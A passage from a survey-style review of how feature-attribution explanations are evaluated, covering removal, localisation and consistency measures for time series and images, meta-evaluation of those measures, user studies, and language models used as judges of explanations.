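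If the explanation is right, the low scores for one class do not show that its maps are bad. The prediction for the normal series in the example depends on the absence of a spike. Testing that requires inserting values that resemble the other class, not removing values. Baer and colleagues recommend testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

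### Removal scores and known locations

In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions that produce these effects. They generated series of 150 steps, each with random noise of variance 1 and one pattern at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a steady rise from zero. In four data sets, the pattern always lasted 60 steps, and its height was 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. In the other four, its height was always 2, and it lasted 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1.

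ResNet and InceptionTime classified about 90 per cent or more of the test series correctly, except that InceptionTime reached 72 per cent on pulses of different heights. The maps came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

Each map received two scores. The location score measures how well high attributions pick out the steps that contain the pattern. It is based on the area A under the precision-recall curve, which for a random map equals the share p of steps that belong to the pattern:

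location score = (A − p)/(1 − p).

A random map therefore scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. The removal score was the degradation score after overwriting as many time steps as the pattern contained, with either zeros or background-like noise.

Location scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but removal scores were higher for class 0 in six. For sine waves of different heights, for example, InceptionTime's occlusion maps had a location score of 0.68 for class 1 and 0.22 for class 0. Within each class and data set, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that located the pattern well was hardly more likely to do well in the removal test.

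The location result makes sense for the data sets with different heights, because a taller pattern stands out more from the noise, and both occlusion and Integrated Gradients tend to give larger scores to values further from the baseline. The removal result may again depend on how the network classifies an overwritten series. Without the pattern, the series belongs to neither class, and training did not determine its label. If the network assigns it to class 1, removing the pattern changes the predictions for class 0 but not for class 1. The removal test would then favour class 0 regardless of the quality of the maps. Testing the networks on pure noise would show whether this happened.

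Nguyen and colleagues found a similar disagreement in one of their synthetic data sets, although they report good agreement overall. Three methods located the planted region less well than random scores did, with an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.16 to 0.24 compared with 0.36. Yet their Explanation Power was 0.43 to 0.53, compared with 0 for random scores.

### Whether the two scores should agree

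Baer and colleagues expected the two scores to agree, reasoning that steps which distinguish the classes should also matter when a test removes them. They also acknowledged that the scores measure different properties and that a network may legitimately rely on a few steps within the pattern.

Suppose the pattern covers 60 of the 150 steps, but the network uses only ten of them. A faithful map ranks those ten steps first and the other 140 in no particular order. The area under its precision-recall curve is about 0.57, so its location score is (0.57 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.28. The removal test can still give the map an excellent result, because overwriting those ten steps is enough to destroy the prediction.

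Redundancy leads to the opposite disagreement, where a map scores well on location but poorly on removal. If any ten steps of the pattern are enough for the network, a map that covers the entire pattern has a location score of 1, but the output does not change until the test has overwritten more than 50 steps.

In the data sets with different pattern lengths, the marked window also probably does not contain all the evidence. A series belongs to class 0 if its pattern stops after 30 steps. The network can detect this only from the steps that follow, so a faithful map might well highlight those steps, but the location score would count them as errors.

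The two scores can therefore disagree even if both work as intended. This makes the contradiction less alarming than Baer and colleagues suggest, but neither score can show that the maps for one class are better than those for another, because the classes differ in how conspicuous their patterns are and in how the network responds to a gap. Comparing several methods on the same class avoids this problem, but the location score still requires evidence that the network uses the whole window.

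### Six measures for the same maps

Löffler and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough and propose six. They applied five of them to two convolutional networks on six UCR data sets. For the sixth, localisation, they used recordings from an electric screwdriver with motion and magnetic sensors, on which other networks had to label the activity at every time step. None of the nine attribution methods did best on all the measures.

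Most of the measures also have a weakness that a useless map could exploit:

| Measure | What it rewards | A useless map that would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | The map changes when random weights replace the learned ones | New random scores each time |
| Faithfulness | The output changes when the test removes high-scoring values | Random scores, if any gap harms the prediction |
| Class sensitivity | The maps for the most and least likely class differ | Any map that reverses its signs for the other class |
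| Robustness | Slightly different inputs have similar maps | The same map for every input |
| Stability within a class | Series of the same class have similar maps, allowing for shifts in time | The same map for every input |
| Localisation | High scores cover the labelled segment | The same score at every step |

The random map in Löffler and colleagues' results confirms the first two weaknesses. For one network on FordB, it scored well on sanity and relatively high on faithfulness (0.57). They infer that the faithfulness scores of the other methods in that case are not entirely reliable either.

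Class sensitivity means little when there are only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If each explanation is the gradient of a class's probability, the maps for the two classes are exact opposites and automatically get the best possible score.

Grad-CAM had by far the best localisation on U-Time, a convolutional network that labelled 83 per cent of the time steps correctly. Löffler and colleagues describe its maps as smooth and continuous. The localisation measure favours such maps because it calculates how much of a labelled segment has scores above a fraction of the map's maximum, without penalising high scores elsewhere. No method worked reliably on an LSTM that labelled 85 per cent of the steps correctly.

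Löffler and colleagues advise users to check faithfulness and sanity first, and to consider the other measures only for methods that pass both. This order is reasonable because a stable or well-placed map is useless if it does not describe the network. But they set no thresholds for passing, and the random map's results show that every stage needs a comparison with chance.

### Overlapping windows and swapped channels

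Many networks process a long recording in overlapping windows, so the same heartbeat can appear at the end of one window and the beginning of the next and receive a different saliency map in each. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, call a method consistent if the relative importance of the values in the overlap stays the same. To test this, they placed real data in the first, middle or last third of a frame, filled the rest with random noise, and correlated the rankings of the saliency scores.

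The rank correlation depended heavily on the type of network. For Integrated Gradients on an ECG data set, it was 0.995 for an LSTM, 0.45 for a transformer and 0.19 for a temporal convolutional network. On a second data set, the values were 0.97, 0.03 and 0.08. A user who gave the transformer two windows containing the same heartbeat could therefore get two quite different maps of it.

Low consistency may be caused by the network rather than the attribution method, because a network can respond differently to the same data when its position or the surrounding noise changes. High consistency doesn't prove that a method is good either, because a map that gave each channel one fixed score would be perfectly consistent.

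Balestra and colleagues also require that when two channels swap places, their scores swap too, because the order of the channels, unlike that of the time steps, has no meaning in itself. This requirement makes sense if the network is retrained on the new order. If it keeps its old weights, a swap may, for example, put humidity readings into the temperature channel, and a faithful map may then look quite different. Balestra and colleagues report that all the methods they tested lacked consistency and robustness to some extent.

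### Testing explanations of forecasts

A removal test on a forecaster has to measure how far the forecast moves, because there is no predicted class whose probability could fall. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) applied such a test to MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting model. MOMENT received 512 past values and predicted the next 72. The explanations scored the most recent 128 values, called lags, separately for each predicted step. The test replaced the highest-scoring lags with the channel's average.

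Li and colleagues devised their own measure, the pass rate. A predicted step passes if

change/|original forecast| ≥ r and change ≥ γ · control change,

where the control change is the effect of removing random or low-scoring lags, r is a minimum size and γ is greater than 1. (A tiny constant in the first denominator prevents division by zero.) The pass rate is the percentage of the 72 steps that meet both conditions. The paper gives no values for r and γ. These are the pass rates on measurements from an electricity transformer (ETTh1), exchange rates, cases of influenza-like illness (ILI) and weather data:

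| Data set | Random | Attention weights | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| ILI | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, passed 99.1 per cent of the time on ETTh1 but only 44.4 per cent on ILI, so testing it on only one of these data sets would have been misleading. The thresholds only partly explain the gap. Removing TimeSHAP's top lags also changed the forecast less on average than removing those of Integrated Gradients on ILI, but more on ETTh1.

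On the weather data, the average change in the forecast was larger for attention weights (0.092) than for TimeSHAP (0.071), but TimeSHAP had the higher pass rate. Removing the lags with the lowest attention weights changed the forecast slightly more than removing those with the highest, so the larger average change is not evidence that the highest-weighted lags were the important ones.

The first condition for passing also depends on the unit. If the forecast is 10 degrees Celsius, a change of one degree is 10 per cent. In kelvin, the same forecast is 283 and the same change is 0.35 per cent. A forecast close to zero passes this condition almost automatically. The comparison with control removals does not have this problem and is more meaningful.

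NVExplain's own success needs a further control. It scores the lags by how much the model's internal representation changes as the window moves forward in time. According to the formula in the paper, the score of lag j is a running total,

S(j) = m₀w₀ + m₁w₁ + … + m₍ⱼ₋₁₎w₍ⱼ₋₁₎,

where each m is the size of one such change and each w is a positive weight. None of the terms can be negative, so the total never falls from one lag to the next. The formula as printed therefore ranks the lags in order of time for every series, whatever the model does. In the paper's example for the weather data, most of the importance falls on recent lags, which suggests that the order runs from the newest value backwards. If so, the test simply deletes the latest readings, and most forecasters depend heavily on those. Li and colleagues compared their method with random lags but not with the most recent ones, so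 one cannot tell whether the internal representation contributed anything to the 96.3 per cent.

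## Whether the measures agree with each other and with human use

On brain scans, training that improved the localisation of attribution maps made their deletion scores slightly worse. On synthetic time series, maps that located the planted pattern well hardly did better in removal tests. In such cases the two measures may reflect different properties, or one of them may measure its property poorly. Psychologists, who face the same problem with questionnaires, call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

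Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that researchers cannot directly test whether a faithfulness measure is valid without ground truth. They can test whether it is reliable, and an unreliable measure cannot be valid.

### Consistency across images, methods and measures

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86 per cent accuracy. They computed maps for each of the 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), DeepSHAP and an edge detector.

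They scored the maps by the average drop in output (AOPC) in both removal orders, MoRF and LeRF. A third measure, single-pixel correlation, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting drops in output with the pixels' scores. The replacement was either the average colour of the data set or a random colour.

The first check treats each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's α measures how well the raters agree:

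α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 if every image produces the same ranking of explanation methods and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with the average colour, partly because most images ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and with random colours 0.13. For single-pixel correlation, α never exceeded 0.18.

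These values are easier to interpret for just two methods. If one of them ranks first on a proportion p of a large number of images, then

α = (2p − 1)².

An α of 0.37 corresponds to a method that wins on about 80 per cent of images, and 0.65 to one that wins on 90 per cent. One method can therefore be clearly better on average even when α is well below the threshold. The results are more worrying for someone deciding which map to trust for one scan than for someone choosing a method for a whole data set. Some of the disagreement may also be genuine, since one method can be better on some images and worse on others.

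The second check measures whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. The average correlation ranged from 0.13 for single-pixel correlation to 0.67 for MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues count a high value as a sign of reliability, but it could also arise because images differ in how much damage they can take before the prediction collapses. If almost any damage to an image is enough, every method produces a large drop, whatever its map shows.

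The third check compares different measures of the same method's maps. Single-pixel correlation was weakly related to the MoRF score, with correlations from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Even when only the replacement colour changed, the two sets of MoRF scores had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

The correlations between MoRF and LeRF ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. These positive values indicate disagreement, because a large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. A map tended to do badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. Images that produce large drops in either order would cause this pattern. The degradation score subtracts one drop from the other, which removes much of what they share.

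The average scores conflicted as well. When the replacement was the average colour, gradient times input was the best method under MoRF and the worst under LeRF. The edge detector was among the best under LeRF, although it has no access to the network. The detector gives low scores to areas of uniform colour, and overwriting these with the average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues therefore advise developers of new measures to look for ways a map could score well without explaining the network.

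The researchers studied one network and one data set, and they say their results illustrate that measures can be unreliable but don't prove that measures always are.

### Harmless and harmful changes

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compares three explanation methods on images of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. One faithfulness measure ranked the gradient first and another ranked it last. The paper's framework, MetaQuantus, tests a measure by disturbing the image or the network's weights. The measure's scores should stay nearly the same after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, and get worse after a disruptive one, which changes it.

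Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the result:

1. Stable scores: the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after minor disturbances. A low p-value means that the scores have shifted systematically.
2. Changed scores: 1 minus the average p-value of the same test for disruptive disturbances.
3. Stable ranking: how often an attribution method keeps its rank after minor disturbances.
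4. Worse scores: how often a map's score gets worse after disruptive disturbances.

The overall score is the average of the four. On ImageNet, the ten measures tested scored between 0.48 and 0.70. The two best were pixel-flipping, which is a removal test, and the parameter randomisation test. Faithfulness correlation scored lowest. It removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drops in output with the total scores the explanation gave those pixels.

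Hedström and colleagues observe that no measure reached the optimum of 1, but most measures could not realistically reach it. If a disturbance makes no systematic difference, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is about 0.5. A measure can do much better only if many of its scores do not change at all, as happens in the pointing game, where each score is a hit or a miss. The realistic maximum for most measures is therefore about (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875.

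The minimum is not 0 either. One can calculate what two useless measures would score, one that gives every map the same value and one that returns random numbers. The ImageNet experiment compared three attribution methods, so a random ranking leaves each method in the same place a third of the time. The first two rows average the results for disturbed images and disturbed weights:

| Measure | Stable scores | Changed scores | Stable ranking | Worse scores | Overall |
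|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Same value for every map (calculated) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation scored close to the random numbers in every column. With the settings used here, it barely distinguished the three methods on individual images. Pixel-flipping clearly did better than chance, but it may react to disruptive disturbances for a trivial reason. It tracks the score of the originally predicted class, and a disturbance that changes the prediction lowers that score before the test removes any pixels.

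Severe damage also should not always change a measure's score. In a linear model, gradient times input gives the exact contribution of each feature relative to a baseline of zero, whatever the weights are. If someone scrambles the weights, the new map is as faithful to the new model as the old map was to the old one. A valid measure of faithfulness should give both maps a perfect score, but MetaQuantus would penalise it because the score did not change. The framework is therefore better at detecting noisy measures than at identifying valid ones. Hedström and colleagues accept that it can establish only reliability.

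### Agreement on scanned documents

Measures agree better when averaged over many inputs. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 measures on networks that process scanned documents such as forms and receipts. Some of these networks use the layout and image of the page as well as the words. The study applied 13 explanation methods to four networks and eight data sets and correlated the rankings that the measures produced.

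Five faithfulness measures agreed strongly: AOPC, sufficiency, the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves, faithfulness correlation, and faithfulness estimation. Sufficiency tests whether the highest-scoring features alone preserve the prediction, and faithfulness estimation is essentially the single-pixel correlation that Tomsett and colleagues tested. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimation had done badly on individual photographs. It probably helped here that the results were averaged and that the tests removed whole words and image patches. Removing one pixel barely changes the output, so noise can easily hide its effect.

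Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other faithfulness measures. Monotonicity is 1 if the output moves in a single direction as the test works through the features in order, and 0 otherwise. It was 0 most of the time. The tests handled 1 per cent of the features at a time, which took about 100 steps. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of a tiny reversal, the probability of scoring 1 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

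The infidelity scores were nearly identical for all methods except the two based on attention weights, so they cannot rank most of the methods. The missing correlation is therefore not evidence that infidelity captures some other aspect of faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues used a version of infidelity that adds noise to the inputs, and other perturbations might have separated the methods better.

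The strong agreement among the other measures is not fully independent evidence either, because they used the same replacement values and feature groups, as did the explanation methods that needed them. Occlusion, which has a built-in advantage in removal tests, ranked best overall.

Methods that scored well also disagreed with each other. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention weights scored best. But for one network that sorted documents into types such as letters and budgets, attention weights placed up to 80 per cent of the most important features in the image of the page, while Integrated Gradients placed most of them in the text. Someone deciding whether the network needs the image would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two methods they used.

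### Shared software and documentation

Quantus, a software library by Hedström and colleagues, provides shared code for measures in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and axioms. OpenXAI, which Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, combines such code with data sets, trained models and public rankings, so that different teams can run the same comparison. These toolkits remove accidental differences between programs, such as different ways of calculating the area under a curve.

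They cannot establish which replacement value is appropriate, whether a measure is valid, or which property matters for a particular use. The measures tested in MetaQuantus came from Quantus, yet the two faithfulness measures differed greatly in reliability. A public ranking could even do harm if developers tune their methods to a measure that gives high scores to the wrong maps.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, address the way researchers report measures. From eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, they identify five recurring faults:

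- Papers introduce measures without stating which property they are meant to capture.
- They report results without the conditions under which the results are valid.
- Few papers that propose a measure test its sensitivity or stability.
- Papers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between measures.
- Code is not always available.

As a remedy, they propose a standard form with four sections to accompany every new measure. The first gives the measure's name, the property it targets, and whether the evidence comes from automatic tests, ordinary users or experts at work. The second lists the model, data and assumptions. The third covers code, validation, known failures and ways to get a good score without a better explanation. The last covers how the measure compares with related measures and which to prefer when they conflict.

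The example card for the deletion score lists two familiar problems, damaged images and redundant features. However, it describes redundancy as something that can make the score "artificially low", whereas a low deletion score is good under the usual definition. The form has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, or for the score of a random map.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

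The surveys also found that most evaluations rely on automatic tests and too few involve people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants. People saw photographs with a classifier's predictions, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs. The maps helped people discover that a classifier of wolves and huskies relied on the background, and learn how a network identified leaves. None of the attribution methods helped on a third task, which used a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness scores did not reliably predict which methods were useful.

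Such a study needs a group that sees no maps. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who ignores the maps and always predicts the correct label will match the classifier's output 90 per cent of the time. If the classifier gets half of the photographs in the study wrong, the same strategy succeeds only half the time.

*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested another task, deciding whether a prediction is correct, with 320 lay people and 11 experts. Overall, attribution maps were no more effective than showing similar images from the training data. When distinguishing dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with people's performance here too.

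Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations in *HIVE*, a study with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell which predictions were correct.

Automatic scores may still measure faithfulness even though they correlate poorly with how useful the maps are to people. A faithful map can be too detailed to read, or it can show which region the network used but not which feature of that region mattered. For example, a map that correctly highlights a dog's ear does not show whether the network responded to its shape or its colour. The correlation estimate is also imprecise because only a few methods were compared. But the results do refute the assumption that a better deletion score makes a map more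 useful.

### Satisfaction without a better explanation

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they can do with it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, claim that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality. They recruited people online to solve chess puzzles with advice from a computer. One group received only recommended moves, a second also received empty explanations, such as that the move was the most advantageous, and a third received useful ones, such as that the move attacks the king and rook at once. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

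The participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then solved up to five without advice. A puzzle's score was

1/√(number of moves × number of seconds),

so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest. The average scores were:

| Group | Practice, with advice | Test, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

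In the test, useful explanations led to significantly higher scores than empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher scores than no explanation. The analysis excluded attempts that were unfinished, were very slow or had many mistakes, which reduced the test data from 371 attempts to 208. The exclusions affected all three groups about equally. The 208 attempts came from only 70 people, so if the analysis treated the attempts as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result.

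Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not support the claim about satisfaction, although their abstract states it as the main finding. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice session (p = 0.504) or with the computer (p = 0.851), and the group without explanations was no less satisfied than the others. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people by interrupting the game. Each group had only about 30 respondents, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the groups were equally satisfied.

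The study does show that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a difference in performance. People who received useful explanations did better in the test than those who received empty ones, yet did not rate the explanations as more informative. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones, and an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which explanations that contradicted people's expectations made a system seem less accurate. A faithful but implausible map could have this second effect, and the loss of trust would then be justified.

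### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models to rate explanations instead. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (whether the explanation helps with a decision) and faithfulness. The model took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. All the explanations were of predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer would cancel a contract, so the results may not apply to heatmaps of images or time series.

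To validate the ratings, 48 people rated four explanations of one such case on eight qualities. Across the 32 pairs of average ratings, the rank correlation between people and the model was 0.693. This correlation combines differences between explanations with differences between qualities. If people and the model both rated the explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation would be high even if they ranked the explanations differently. Over the whole study, the model's average rating was 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability.

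For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.894 for actionability to 1 for simplicity. Each correlation was computed from only four explanations, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation would occur by chance about one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues therefore treat these results as exploratory.

Judging faithfulness also requires information about what the explained model computes. GPT-5.4 received the prediction, some of the input values, the model type and the name of the explanation method, but it could not run the model on altered inputs. Its faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to a MoRF removal score (−0.127), but correlated at up to 0.749 with the stability of the explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the second correlation may arise partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Because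 the prompt named the method, the ratings may also reflect what GPT-5.4 had learned about each method's reputation. Repeating the test with the names hidden or swapped would show how much they affected the ratings.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and having people check selected results. This is reasonable for rating clarity, which a reader can judge from the explanation alone, but faithfulness can only be guessed from the same information.

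### Usefulness as the final test

Some researchers regard usefulness to people as the final test of an explanation. Even a map with good removal scores has little value to a developer if it does not help find faults, or to a physician if it does not improve decisions. Although the correct map is unknown, a user study can still compare people's answers with known facts, such as the correct diagnosis or the classifier's actual output.

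The objection is that an unfaithful explanation can also help people. The comment that a chess move forks the king and rook is true and instructive even if the computer found the move in a different way. Similarly, an edge detector that outlines a tumour might help a physician see it without revealing anything about the network. Such explanations may be good enough for teaching chess or finding tumours, but not for deciding whether the network will work in another hospital.

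A map can also raise people's accuracy merely by persuading them to follow the model. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and a person working alone is right 60 per cent of the time. A map that persuades the person to follow every prediction raises their accuracy to 80 per cent, even if the map is random, but the person then also accepts every mistake the model makes. Studies should therefore compare people with maps, people without maps and the model alone, and should report separately how people do when the model is wrong.

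The outcomes of user studies differ in how an unfaithful map could improve them:

| Outcome | What researchers record | How an unfaithful map could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation | The map looks sensible |
| Trust | How often people accept predictions | The map makes all predictions more convincing, including wrong ones |
| Accuracy of decisions | How often people reach the right answer | The map persuades people to follow a model that is more accurate than they are, or points out the object |
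| Prediction of the model | How often people foresee the model's output on new inputs | The map leads people to expect correct answers from a model that is usually right |

Asking people to predict the model's output comes closest to testing faithfulness, provided that the new inputs include enough of the model's mistakes. For example, only maps that highlight the snow would help a person anticipate the mistakes of the classifier of wolves and huskies. Even then, accurate predictions show only that the maps conveyed something true about the model's behaviour, and some of the scores in them may still be wrong. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because the map may be unfaithful or the person may have been unable to read it.
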